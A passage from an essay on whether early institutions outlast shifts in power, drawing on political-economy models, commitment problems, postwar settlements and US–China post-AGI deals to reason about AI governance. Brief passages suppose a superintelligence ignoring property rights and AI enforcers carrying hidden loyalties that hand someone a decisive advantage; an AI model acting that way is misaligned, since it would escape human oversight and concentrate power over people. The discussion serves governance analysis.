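Power can also override rules within a country. Acemoglu and Robinson wanted to explain why countries can change their political institutions repeatedly while their economies keep favouring the same people. Colombia had eight constitutions in the nineteenth century and Bolivia had eleven, yet rural labour relations in much of Latin America changed little.

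Their model has a small group of landowners and a large number of workers. The two groups disagree about wages. Landowners have to pay the going rate in a competitive labour market but can pay less under repressive rules. For simplicity, total output is the same in both cases, so the rules affect only how it is divided.

Each year goes as follows:

1. Landowners decide how much to spend on de facto power, for example by lobbying, bribing politicians or hiring armed men.
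2. Chance determines how well the workers organise that year. If the country is a democracy, they also get a fixed bonus, which represents the de jure power that comes with votes.
3. Whichever group has more power chooses this year's labour rules and decides whether the country will be a democracy next year.

Suppose ten landowners each spend 3 units a year under a dictatorship, and each unit buys one unit of power, for a total of 30. If the workers' own power is below 30 in 70 percent of years, the landowners win 70 percent of the time. Now the country becomes a democracy, which gives the workers 20 extra units of power. If the landowners changed nothing, they would win only when the workers' own power was below 10. Instead, each landowner spends 5 units, which raises their total power to 50. That beats the workers' total whenever the workers' own power is below 30, so the landowners still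 win 70 percent of the time.

It may seem too convenient that they spend exactly enough to cancel the bonus. The reason is that each landowner keeps spending until the last unit only just pays for itself:

*a* × *f*(*P* − *b*) × *G* = 1

Here *a* is the power that one unit of money buys, *P* is the landowners' total power and *b* is the democratic bonus, which is zero under a dictatorship. *G* is what one landowner gains if the group wins, including the benefit of starting next year under a dictatorship. The function *f* gives the likelihood that the workers' power is at the level where a little more spending would change the result. The right-hand side is the cost of the unit. Democracy doesn't change *a*, *G* or the cost, so *P* must rise by the full amount of the bonus to keep *P* − *b* the same. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance, because the probability of each kind of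 labour rule stays the same when the political system changes.

Democracy does hurt the landowners, because each of them now spends 2 more units a year to get the same result. A larger bonus makes democracy more expensive for them, so they try harder to avoid it, and in the baseline model their chance of winning goes up. A moderately strong reform can therefore be worse for the workers than a weak one.

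The landowners also win more often when there are fewer of them. Each one pays the whole cost of their own contribution but shares the benefit with the rest, which tempts everyone to leave the spending to others. The temptation is weaker in a small group. This is relevant to AI because a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, while their decisions affect billions of people. But the landowners in the model all want the same thing, whereas AI companies are rivals, and one of them may support a rule because it would hurt another.

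### When the offset is incomplete

Invariance depends on two rather special assumptions. The bonus must be a fixed amount, and money must buy power at the same constant rate in both political systems. If either fails, the landowners still push back against a reform, but they may not cancel it completely.

In one extension, democracy makes it harder to turn money into power, perhaps because courts punish bribery or the police disband private militias. If each unit of spending buys only half as much power in a democracy, the ten landowners in the example would have to spend 100 units instead of 50 to restore their old odds. That isn't worthwhile for them, so they win less often than they would under a dictatorship. A country that is democratic this year is then more likely to be democratic next year, so early political institutions do have a lasting influence.

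Another extension assumes that a group returning to power can't reverse everything at once. The landowners can restore only some of the repressive labour rules in the first year, so winning is worth less to them and they win less often in a democracy. But where democracy hasn't arrived yet, landowners spend more on preventing it, because they know its reforms will be slow to undo.

The most pessimistic extension assumes that abolishing democracy takes more power than controlling its economic policy. Landowners may then be strong enough to set wages but too weak to end elections. Acemoglu and Robinson call this "captured democracy". Under their assumptions, repressive labour rules are more likely in a democracy than in a dictatorship, because landowners in a democracy have an extra reason to spend money on gaining power: they might gain enough to abolish it. Workers continue to defend democracy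 only because they value it for other reasons. The comparison with dictatorship depends on what the model assumes about chance, but the problem of capture is more general. A public body with formal authority over AI might survive for decades, holding votes and publishing decisions, while the companies it oversees get most of the rules they want.

Strong democratic institutions can last in the model. Suppose the workers' own power is −25 in their worst year, meaning they are so disorganised that the landowners would win without spending anything. A bonus of 20 raises the workers' power to −5 that year, so the landowners still have some chance of winning without spending, and a little spending improves it. A bonus of 40 keeps the workers' power at 15 or higher. A landowner who spends a few units alone then achieves nothing, so if no one else is spending, no landowner has a reason to start,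 and democracy becomes permanent because they all give up.

But even a bonus of 40 might not be enough. If every landowner expects the others to spend heavily, each may find it worthwhile to do the same, so either the old outcome or the new one can occur. Which one does can depend on what they expect of each other. Expectations played the same role in the markets of the first view, where people joined a network because they thought others would. A reform is therefore more likely to last if everyone believes it will.

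Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that a reform works best if it also reduces what the elite can gain from controlling politics, or its ability to buy that control. For AI, this suggests that giving the public seats on a company's board would achieve more if combined with a tax on the profits that make those seats valuable. They use historical cases, including the US South after the Civil War, to illustrate their model, not to test it.

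The model also leaves out changes in who owns property, which are important for AI. The same landowners own the land under every political system, so the distribution of property is an early arrangement that persists even when constitutions change. If the model is a good guide, early decisions about who owns chips and data centres could have more influence than early decisions about who gets to vote on their use. But a technology that made the old elite's property worthless would remove the source of its power, and the model doesn't cover who would replace it.

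### Promises that stop being worth keeping

A commitment problem arises when a party will later gain by breaking its promise, which can make even a sincere promise hard to believe. The political scientist James Fearon used this idea in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to help explain why states sometimes fight costly wars when a settlement would leave both sides better off. Robert Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which emphasises large and rapid shifts in power.

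The following illustration is a simplified version of their reasoning. Two parties share something worth 1 in total. One of them, the leader, has promised to leave the other a share *s*, so keeping the promise is worth 1 − *s* to the leader. If the leader breaks it, the two fight, whether with armies, lawsuits or a price war. The leader wins everything with probability *p* and otherwise gets nothing. Fighting costs the leader *c*, measured as a share of the prize, so breaking the promise is worth *p* − *c* on average. The leader keeps the promise only if 1 − *s* is at least *p* − *c*, which means:

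*s* ≤ 1 − *p* + *c*

The table gives the largest share that the leader will leave the other side.

| Leader's chance of winning (*p*) | If a breach costs 0.1 | If a breach costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

With even odds and a cost of 0.1, the leader will honour an agreement to split the prize equally, and will keep honouring it until the leader's chance of winning passes 60 percent. At 95 percent, the leader will break any promise to leave the other side more than 0.15.

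The other side can foresee this, and that can cause a conflict nobody wants. Suppose the prize is worth 1 unit a year for ten years. The odds are even now, but after a year the leader's chance of winning a fight will rise to 95 percent. In a fight, each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of whatever is still at stake. If the other side waits, it can count on at most 0.15 a year for the last nine years, or 1.35 in total. Even if the leader gave it everything in the first year, it would end up with only 2.35. Fighting immediately gives it an even chance of all 10 units, minus the 1 unit lost by fighting, which is worth 4 on average. So it fights, and the leader can also expect 4. An equal split for the whole ten years would have given each of them 5. The leader would accept that split today, but it has no way to show that it would still accept it next year.

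A slower shift would be less dangerous, because the leader could make up for each small loss as it happened, but an intelligence explosion might leave no time for that. A government that expected a rival's AI to give it overwhelming superiority within a year would have a strong reason to act before then, even if the rival had signed a generous treaty and intended to keep it.

In the formula, once strength has shifted, an early arrangement affects the outcome only if it has changed *p*, the leader's chance of winning, or *c*, the leader's loss from a breach. The agreement's wording has no effect of its own. Export controls on chips, a decision to publish a model's weights or the first allocation of sites for power stations could change *p* by affecting who becomes strong. An arrangement can raise *c* by making the leader depend on foreign suppliers, giving allies a reason to retaliate together,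 or letting courts seize assets that the leader can't easily move. When *p* is 0.95 and *c* is 0.1, the other side can rely on a share of 0.15. Cutting *p* to 0.65 or raising *c* to 0.4 would triple that share to 0.45.

Because *c* is a share of the prize, a penalty of a fixed dollar amount deters less as AI becomes more valuable. A $10 billion fine is a fifth of a $50 billion prize but a hundredth of a $1 trillion one. The extreme case would be a superintelligence that could ignore property rights at no cost (*p* = 1 and *c* = 0). It would have no selfish reason to leave anyone anything.

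The formula also describes a simpler leader than most real ones, one that cares only about the prize, knows its odds and will never need the other side's trust again. A company that signs hundreds of contracts a year may keep one it would rather break, because breaking it would make the others harder to negotiate. This is another reason *c* can be high, but it applies only while the company still needs partners.

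### Why the strong still fight over rules

Powerful states and companies work hard to influence rules, which would be odd if rules had so little effect. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, a reply to Mearsheimer, Keohane and Martin (1995) asked why anyone would want to expand institutions that don't matter. Mearsheimer had blamed ideology, arguing that American policymakers disliked realism and had adopted a more congenial theory. Keohane and Martin found such a collective delusion implausible because realist ideas were prominent in policy discussions. Ruggie (1995), in another reply, pointed out that after the Second World War American officials had pursued institutional aims, including NATO and European unification, over the objections of realists. This shows that the strongest state of the time took institutions seriously, though not that its officials were right to do so.

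Mearsheimer's article suggests a better answer than delusion, but it weakens his conclusion. He writes that powerful states shape institutions to maintain their share of world power "or even increase it". If a well-designed rule can increase a state's share of power, the rule does more than reflect a distribution of power that would have been the same without it.

Krasner had earlier gone further, comparing power and international rules to two tectonic plates, as Keohane (2010) describes in *Stephen Krasner*. States create rules that fit the distribution of power at the time. Power then shifts while the rules stay mostly still, and pressure builds until there is a sudden break. In the meantime, the rules can change what states want and how strong they are. If the break takes decades to come, a rule could help decide who is strong by then. This is much closer to the first view than Mearsheimer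 would accept.

The strong also have a more ordinary reason to want rules. Keohane argues that power without authority, meaning without a recognised right to rule, takes a lot of resources and is difficult to sustain. A dominant AI company would spend less effort if customers and smaller firms followed its protocol by habit than if it had to threaten each of them. Such a rule might bind everyone except the company that wrote it, so this reason is compatible with the view that power overrides rules.

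Heavy spending on lobbying therefore shows that rules bind for a while, which is enough to reject the claim that they never have an independent effect. It doesn't show that they survive a shift in power. Suppose an AI company expects a licensing law to cost it $500 million a year, and also expects to be powerful enough to have the law repealed after four years. Stopping the law is still worth up to $2 billion to the company. Similarly, the landowners in Acemoglu and Robinson's model pay for influence because the labour rules set wages until the next contest.

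The size of the spending would be more informative. If the company expected the same law to last thirty years, stopping it would be worth up to $15 billion, before discounting future losses. But to interpret the spending, an outsider would need to know what the law costs the company each year and how likely the lobbying is to succeed. A company that expects to become weaker has another reason to spend on rules now, since it may need their protection later.

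## The view that rules hold while power is divided

People who take a middle position agree with the realists that the wording of a rule restrains nobody. But they argue that a rule can bind even the strongest party if breaking it would unite enough of the others, since hardly any ruler, company or state is stronger than everyone else combined. A company that may need a rule's protection later also has a reason to keep the rule now, but only if others would punish it for a breach. Such a rule is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it because of how the others would respond to a breach. On this view, whether an early rule lasts depends on how power is divided when people make it, and on whether power stays divided.

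### A ruler and two groups

Governments have armies and most citizens don't, so it isn't obvious why any government respects its citizens' rights. The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated this as a coordination problem among the citizens. His game has a ruler and two groups, A and B, and the ruler is stronger than either group but weaker than both together. To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose the ruler's strength is 10, each group's strength is 6, and each group has an income of 10 units. The game goes as follows:

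1. The ruler decides whether to take 4 units from one group, from both or from neither.
2. Each group decides whether to resist, which costs it 1 unit, without knowing what the other will do.
3. If both resist, they remove the ruler and recover what the ruler took. Otherwise the ruler stays in office and keeps the money.

Suppose the ruler takes 4 units from A alone. The groups then end up with these amounts:

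| | B resists | B stands by |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | A 9, B 9 | A 5, B 10 |
| A stands by | A 6, B 9 | A 6, B 10 |

B does better by standing by, whatever A does. A can work this out, so it won't give up 1 unit to fight alone and lose. The theft therefore succeeds, even though the two groups could have defeated the ruler together. The ruler would be safer still if it gave B one of the four stolen units.

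A careful ruler robs one group at a time, because robbing both at once is riskier. Each group would then have 6 units if neither resisted and 9 if both did, so each would want to resist if it expected the other to.

The groups can do better if the game repeats every year. Suppose they agree to resist together whenever the ruler takes anything from either of them. If B stands by instead, the agreement collapses, and from then on the ruler robs one group each year, chosen at random. B would save 1 unit now but lose an average of 2 units a year, starting next year. B will therefore keep the agreement unless it values each year less than a third as much as the year before. A ruler who expects this takes nothing, so the groups never have to resist.

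However, the groups need to agree on which acts to resist. If A regards every new tax as theft while B objects only to seizures of land, A can't count on B when the ruler raises a tax. A rule against new taxes without a vote in the assembly solves this by giving them a focal point. Even a tiny tax would then be dangerous for the ruler if the assembly hadn't approved it, because each group would expect the other to resist.

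Weingast applied his model to England's Glorious Revolution. In the 1680s the crown moved against the Whigs while many of their rivals, the Tories, stood by. James II then alienated the Tories as well, and leading members of both parties invited William of Orange to intervene. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed things a monarch must not do, such as raising money without Parliament's consent. Weingast argues that this list gave the two parties a shared idea of which acts they would oppose together.

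Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that a legal order can exist without a central authority to punish people. Ordinary people can punish offenders themselves, for example by refusing to deal with them, if an institution defines what counts as an offence. They predict that this works only if the institution has qualities such as clarity, openness and stability. A norm that AI companies should "act responsibly" would fail on clarity, since every company could claim to be following it. It would be easier to organise a response to a company that broke a norm of publishing safety tests before each release.

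The same structure could arise in computing hardware. Suppose a cloud company rents chips to two AI developers and could profit by cutting one off and using the chips itself. The move would pay off if the other developer kept renting, but not if both left. It may be unclear whether a sudden price rise or a delay during a shortage counts as cutting a developer off. A rule requiring ninety days' notice before the company withdraws reserved chips would settle this in advance, and it could have some force even without a court to enforce it.

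### When the others cannot or will not unite

In the game, the rule makes a difference only while the ruler's strength is between 6 and 12. If it rises from 10 to 13, A and B lose even when they resist together, so their agreement is worthless, although its text is the same and both still believe in it. If the ruler's strength falls to 5, each group can defend itself and hardly needs an agreement.

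Before the American Civil War, politicians tried for decades to keep the number of slaveholding states equal to the number of free states, so that the South could block hostile laws in the Senate. California upset the balance by joining as a free state in 1850, and Minnesota and Oregon later widened the gap. Weingast's *American Civil War Project* describes Lincoln's Republicans as a large material threat to the slaveholding economy once this "balance rule" had failed. Eleven of the fifteen slaveholding states seceded after the election of 1860. The rule lasted while each side could block the other. It also served slaveholders at the expense of the people they enslaved, who had no part in the bargain and, without a share of power, got no protection from it.

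But rules can help keep power divided. Weingast argues in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* that federalism was critical to protecting English and American markets from confiscation by the state. A regional government with its own taxes and officials is harder for the centre to overwhelm. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) observe in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* that most national constitutions last less than two decades. They argue that a durable one must, among other things, lower the stakes of politics for ordinary citizens and powerful elites. A party that can lose an election without losing its property has less reason to support a coup. Early institutions therefore have more influence than the game implies, because it takes the players' strengths as given.

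A harder problem is that B may feel safe. If the ruler only ever robs A, perhaps because A belongs to an unpopular religion, B has no reason to help A unless it believes it might be next. B has some reason to believe this, because the ruler's promise to leave B alone has the same commitment problem as any other promise by the strong, but people have often been slow to see it.

Apolte (2018), in *A Theory of Autocratic Transition*, doubts that the public can restrain a ruler in this way. People who join a protest risk injury or arrest even if it succeeds, while those who stay home get the same benefits. Repeating the game can solve this, as Weingast proposed, but Apolte points out that repeated games can produce almost any outcome. For example, if A and B each expect the other always to stand by, both will stand by forever. The model therefore shows how a rule could restrain a ruler but doesn't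 establish that it will.

Apolte looks instead at the officials a leader needs, such as judges and police chiefs. Suppose an official's job is worth 1, and would be worth 2 if the leader escaped all constitutional limits. Suppose also that enough other officials are going along with the attempt, but the leader still has to win one more election. If officials who took part have only a 20 percent chance of keeping their jobs after the leader loses, joining is worthwhile when the leader has more than a 44 percent chance of winning. If lax punishment raises their chance of keeping their jobs to 80 percent, joining is worthwhile when the leader's chance is above 17 percent. In both cases, an official who expects most colleagues to refuse will also refuse.

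This is a more promising account of how a rule might hold inside an AI company. Few members of the public could do much about a chief executive who ignored the company's charter, but engineers, directors and suppliers could if each expected enough of the others to join them in refusing to cooperate.

### Why a leading state might bind itself

In *After Victory*, the political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2000) argues that the strong sometimes choose restraint, unlike the ruler in Weingast's game, who would prefer to be free of it. He studied the settlements that followed major wars, when one state had suddenly become much more powerful than the rest. Such a state can dominate the others, leave them to their disputes, or build institutions that limit every state, including itself. Ikenberry finds that leading states relied increasingly on institutions in the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945.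 Between 1944 and 1951 the United States, at the height of its power, led the creation of the United Nations, NATO and the institutions that still manage much of international finance.

In the bargain he describes, the leading state gives up some of what it could take immediately, and in return weaker states accept an order that will favour the leading state for a long time. Weaker states worry about domination and abandonment, and binding institutions make both less likely.

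Suppose a state expects to be dominant for ten years and then fairly ordinary for twenty. It would get 65 units a year at first by dominating the others, after its spending on threats and garrisons, and 40 a year later. Under common institutions it would get 60 a year throughout. Over thirty years, domination yields 1,450 units and the institutions yield 1,800. But if the other states abandoned the rules as soon as its dominance ended, the leading state would get only 1,400 by binding itself. The rules would have to last at least three years after its decline for it to gain more by binding itself than by dominating. A leading state will therefore bind itself only if it already expects institutions to outlast the power behind them, perhaps for the reasons given by supporters of the first view.

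Ikenberry says institutions of this kind limit the "returns to power". A state that gains an advantage can use it only in limited ways, so the others can accept a loss without fearing that it is permanent. He thinks democracies are better at committing to such limits.

He also expects institutional bargains to be easier when power is more unequal, because the leader has more to offer and the others have more to fear. This is compatible with the idea that rules need divided power if the leader, however strong, still wants something that others can withhold. In 1945 the United States wanted allies, military bases and trading partners. A country whose AI systems could supply everything it needed might want none of these, and by Ikenberry's argument it would then have no reason to restrain itself.

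Realists object more simply that a state strong enough to lead an international order can usually leave it. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, calls Ikenberry's *After Victory* a "hugely successful first step" but doubts that institutions such as NATO and the World Trade Organization really bind anyone. Ikenberry writes that the United States tried to bind other states while keeping itself as free as possible. It invaded Iraq in 2003 without the explicit approval of the United Nations Security Council. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After victory*, revisits his argument in light of that war and the rise of China. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement.

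Ikenberry's main evidence against this view is that relations among the industrial democracies stayed stable after the Soviet threat disappeared. Some realists explain this by saying that the United States was too far ahead for anyone to bother opposing it. Both explanations fit the 1990s, and they will be much easier to tell apart once American power has declined a good deal. *Pushing Restraint*, a review in The National Interest, objects that the idea of a "leading state" always needs qualifying and that Ikenberry neglects the Soviet Union's part in shaping the United Nations Charter. If the point about the Charter is right, the postwar order was partly a bargain between rivals, which fits the idea of divided power better than a story about one far-sighted winner.

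### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

Ikenberry's leading states negotiate after they have won, but rivals who don't yet know which of them will win may agree to much more, because an agreement would protect whichever of them loses. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this argument to the United States and China before an intelligence explosion.

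In its main example, one of the two countries will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all rivals. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both countries are cautious, in that they value every tenfold increase in resources equally, so going from 1,000 units to 10,000 is no better than going from 10 to 100. Under this logarithmic utility, 10,000 units are worth 4 (since 10⁴ = 10,000) and 1 unit is worth 0.

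A country with probability *p* of winning therefore values the race at:

*p* × 4 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 4*p*

At even odds this is 2, which is also the value of 100 units (10² = 100), so each country would trade its 50% chance of 10,000 units for a guaranteed 100. An even split gives each of them 5,000. That is about what the race yields on average, so all the benefit of splitting comes from removing the risk of ending up with 1.

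The value of 5,000 units is about 3.7, so a country accepts an even split if 4*p* is no more than 3.7, or *p* is no more than about 0.92. Its rival's chance of winning is 1 − *p*, and the rival applies the same test. Both therefore accept an even split as long as *p* is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside this range a deal is still possible, but the stronger country will insist on more than half:

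| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it will accept | Least the other will accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.80 | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Whether a country with a 90 percent chance of winning would settle for half depends heavily on the assumption about utility. If the value of resources instead rises with their square root, the two sides are less cautious. The race is then worth 1 + 99*p* and 5,000 units are worth about 70.7, so both sides accept an even split only if *p* is between about 0.30 and 0.70. If they care only about the number of units, the range shrinks to almost nothing. A government that mainly wants safety and prosperity for its own people may be as cautious as the example assumes. One that wants its ideology to prevail everywhere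 may not be, because half the world would achieve only half of its goal.

How much the loser keeps also matters. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, the original range would narrow to between about 0.15 and 0.85. Rivals who fear annihilation have more reason to make a deal than rivals who expect a tolerable second place.

Forethought also argues that, whatever the current odds are, waiting shrinks the total the two sides can expect to bargain over. Suppose the stronger side has an 80 percent chance today, and that in a year this will be either 60 percent or 100 percent, with equal probability. There are 8,409 units to bargain over today, but in a year there will be either about 9,700 or none, an average of roughly 4,850. The stronger side may still be tempted to wait for a better position. But the weaker side can offer it a larger share to sign now, and both gain because the total is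 larger.

### How to make the deal hold

Keeping the deal is harder than signing it. If either country could later abandon an even split and race, then in the original example it would do so once its chance of winning passed 92 percent. This is the commitment problem again. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's summary of the paper, commented that history is full of stronger parties breaking their deals. The paper considers several remedies.

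One way to keep power divided is for the two countries to grow at matching rates, so that neither gets close to a decisive advantage. Each would retaliate against small breaches of the rules before they became large ones. Cold War arms control worked somewhat like this, with satellites and inspectors checking compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues suggested an AI version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which relies on similar deterrence. Matched growth works only if each side can see what the other is doing, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future.

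Secrecy is the main weakness of this view. Suppose two countries with equal AI capacity agree to double it every year, but one secretly doubles its capacity every six months. It will have twice its rival's capacity after one year and four times as much after two. This could be harder to detect than a missile buildup, because inspectors could count silos from space, whereas a better training method might fit on a laptop.

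The countries could instead renegotiate in stages. The first deal might cover only resources that will be useful within twenty years, with talks on the rest towards the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, which arguably made it easier to sign. However, a country that has pulled ahead by the time of the talks will demand better terms, which removes much of the insurance. Both countries also know the date in advance, so they may race to be stronger by then, which could wreck the first deal before it expires.

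A stranger possibility is that each country could build AI systems that bind its own government. These systems might retaliate automatically if the other side broke the deal, like the Soviet "Dead Hand" system for nuclear weapons, but in proportion to the breach. They might also damage their own country if its government broke the deal. This would directly increase the harm a country suffers for a breach. But each government would have to verify that its rival's system works as claimed, which is at least as hard as verifying the rival's growth. It would also have to trust its own system not to misfire, and current methods for making AI systems behave as intended are a poor basis for that trust.

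Finally, the two countries could jointly build an enforcer, such as an AI-run military force strong enough to deter them both. In the past, any world police force powerful enough to be credible would also have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Forethought thinks AI might change this, because both sides could help design the controlling systems and check that nobody had tampered with them. But a flaw or hidden loyalty in those systems could still give someone the decisive advantage the deal was meant to prevent.

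A gentler version is to merge some functions, as European countries did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make conflict between them less thinkable. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly. They would have to start while they still needed each other, because a country about to win has little reason to collaborate.

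Forethought is unsure whether such a deal is possible but "more hopeful than not", partly because the methods can support one another. But the methods would all be new, and governments would have to rely on them early in an intelligence explosion, before anyone had tested them much.

### The case for waiting

Even an enforceable deal might be a mistake. People would be making enormous decisions before they understood what they were giving up, and better enforcement would make the damage harder to undo. Most countries don't let children sign long-term employment contracts, even if the children want to, and adults facing an intelligence explosion may be in a similar position. They might realise later that they reasoned badly when they signed, which is a different problem from one side losing the bet, as happens with any insurance.

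This applies to individuals as well as states. Suppose that after AI transforms the economy, Annie and Bob will either both have 100 units or both have 10, with equal probability. Bob is cautious, so he promises Annie 30 units if they are rich, and she promises him 8 if they aren't. He will then have 70 or 18, which he prefers because it is less risky, and she will have 130 or 2, which she prefers because the average is higher. But if most of the money will arrive later as a government handout, they have to pledge income they don't yet have, and courts in common-law countries generally won't enforce a pledge of income from a contract that doesn't exist yet.

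Russia's experience in the 1990s supports this caution. The government gave every citizen vouchers representing a share of the national wealth. Most people knew little about shares and were struggling with hyperinflation, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. People who make the same mistake with their share of the proceeds of AI may have no way to earn the money back, because AI may have taken over the work they could have done.

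Forethought replies that governments could allow some early deals without allowing all of them. They could require people to show that they understand a deal before signing it, or let courts void deals that were clearly unwise from the start. The parties could also agree in advance to let a future AI model decide whether a deal was clearly unwise from the start. Expiry dates would limit the damage from a bad deal between states.

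However, safeguards that make a deal easier to escape also make it less reliable. If the United States and China could void their agreement because one of them had misjudged it, the country that pulled ahead would soon claim a misjudgment to get out. As already noted, an expiry date may lead both sides to race to be ahead when it arrives.

Caps on what each side can stake look better. Forethought suggests that nobody should be able to stake more than, say, 10 percent of their claim on future resources. Suppose the two countries applied a similar limit, splitting a tenth of the 10,000 units equally and letting the winner keep the rest, so that the winner got 9,500 units and the loser 500. At even odds, this deal is worth about 2,180 guaranteed units to each side, compared with 100 if there is no deal. An even split would give each side 5,000, but the winner would have to give up half the total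 instead of 5 percent. By the earlier reasoning about credible promises, even a country certain of victory would keep its promise if breaking it would lose the country slightly more than 5 percent of the prize.

None of these safeguards helps people who aren't party to the deal. Forethought says that such voluntary agreements leave everyone involved better off and hurt nobody else. That is plausible for Annie and Bob, but less so for two governments dividing most of the world's future resources, since about four-fifths of humanity lives in other countries. Those people might prefer two dominant powers to one. They might also prefer to wait until they could take part in the negotiations.

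A possible compromise is to settle the procedure early and the terms later. Governments could agree now on a measure of AI progress that would trigger a month's pause in development and a conference to negotiate the terms. By then they would understand the stakes better and have AI advisers to help them. But they would also know more about who was winning, so there would be less left to bargain over. The leading country would have to pause for a month and attend talks whose results it might soon be able to ignore.

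## Evidence from technical standards and networks

An agreement about AI that rivals sign before anyone is ahead is useful only if it still holds once somebody is. Nobody has tried one yet, but there is a long record for technical standards and networks, some of which have outlived the companies and governments that set them up. In each case, it matters both whether the early standard lasted and whether it gave anyone lasting power, and the answers to these two questions often differ.

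### QWERTY

The QWERTY keyboard takes its name from the first six letters of its top row. Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, developed it with his partners between 1867 and 1873. In his typewriter, metal bars carrying the letters swung up to strike the paper, and they could jam if the typist hit keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873.

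David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of lock-in. He estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Some rival typewriters had no typebars to jam. Another keyboard, the "Ideal", had a main row of ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began offering QWERTY as well.

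David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. Touch typists memorize a particular layout, so they had more reason to learn QWERTY as more offices bought QWERTY typewriters, and offices had more reason to buy those machines as more typists learned QWERTY. Retraining people was expensive, while changing the keys on a machine was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. This is roughly Arthur's model with a market for skills added.

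David's more controversial claim is that the industry settled on the wrong system. In the 1930s August Dvorak patented a keyboard that he said was faster and easier to learn. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied in *The Fable of the Keys* that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior.

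*Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996), Liebowitz and Margolis's shorter account, describes the Navy report. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent, while eighteen who had extra training on QWERTY gained 28 percent. But the report compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the average of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Typists improve during their first few tests, so averaging raised the QWERTY group's starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that this alone cut the group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was also the Navy's top expert on such studies and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

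A better-controlled government study in the 1950s reached the opposite conclusion. Ten typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY typists improved faster.

In *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, Kay (2011) defends David with three ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis themselves cite. The studies put Dvorak's keyboard 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent ahead, and Kay argues that a margin that size would normally be enough to win a market. But if the true figure is 5 percent, a typist who spends 100 hours retraining has to type for another 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, to make up the lost time. An employer who paid for the training could lose the typist before then. Dvorak's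 keyboard could therefore be slightly better without anyone having much reason to switch. Puffert also accepts that the costs of switching outweigh the benefits, but he thinks history left people with a somewhat less efficient keyboard. He notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about who taught touch typing.

Whoever is right about typing speeds, the QWERTY layout has given nobody control over anyone else. It has lasted for about 150 years, far longer than Remington's typewriters, but rival manufacturers could copy it, and changing the keys on an old machine cost only $5 in the 1930s.

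### Railway gauges

A railway's gauge is the distance between its rails, and trains built for one gauge generally can't run on another. Puffert's *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* describes how the continent's railways adopted six gauges and later abandoned nearly all of them. By the mid-1860s the eastern half of North America had nine regions, each with one main gauge. From an average point on the network, a train could reach only about 18 percent of the continent's track without a change of gauge.

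Some early railways chose their track gauge almost by accident. Promoters of one in Ohio reportedly liked the whistle of a locomotive that another customer had ordered and then cancelled. They bought it and built their track to fit, at 4 feet 10 inches, and most of the state adopted the same gauge. The South chose 5 feet partly because it was a round number.

Others chose a gauge to gain power over trade. The New York promoters of the Erie Railroad wanted to keep their traffic off other companies' lines, and thought an unusual 6-foot gauge would do this better than the existing legal ban on connections. North Carolina prohibited the southern gauge to steer the state's goods to its own ports. These strategies failed as long-distance traffic grew, because a different gauge also kept out traffic from other railways. In 1873 the Erie's managers concluded that they couldn't compete for through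 traffic without the gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches common elsewhere, and they began laying a third rail for it.

By 1890 a train could reach 90 percent of the network from an average point. Low conversion costs helped. Most of the cost of building a railway goes into preparing the ground, which usually didn't need to be redone, and the southern lines spent an estimated $150 a mile on moving rails and adapting trains. Companies that stood to gain could also pay others to convert. Two American railways covered much of the cost of adding a third rail across southern Ontario, which connected their networks. Where conversion costs more, old gauges have survived. Puffert reports an estimate of $5 billion for converting Spain's railways, whose gauge still differs from France's.

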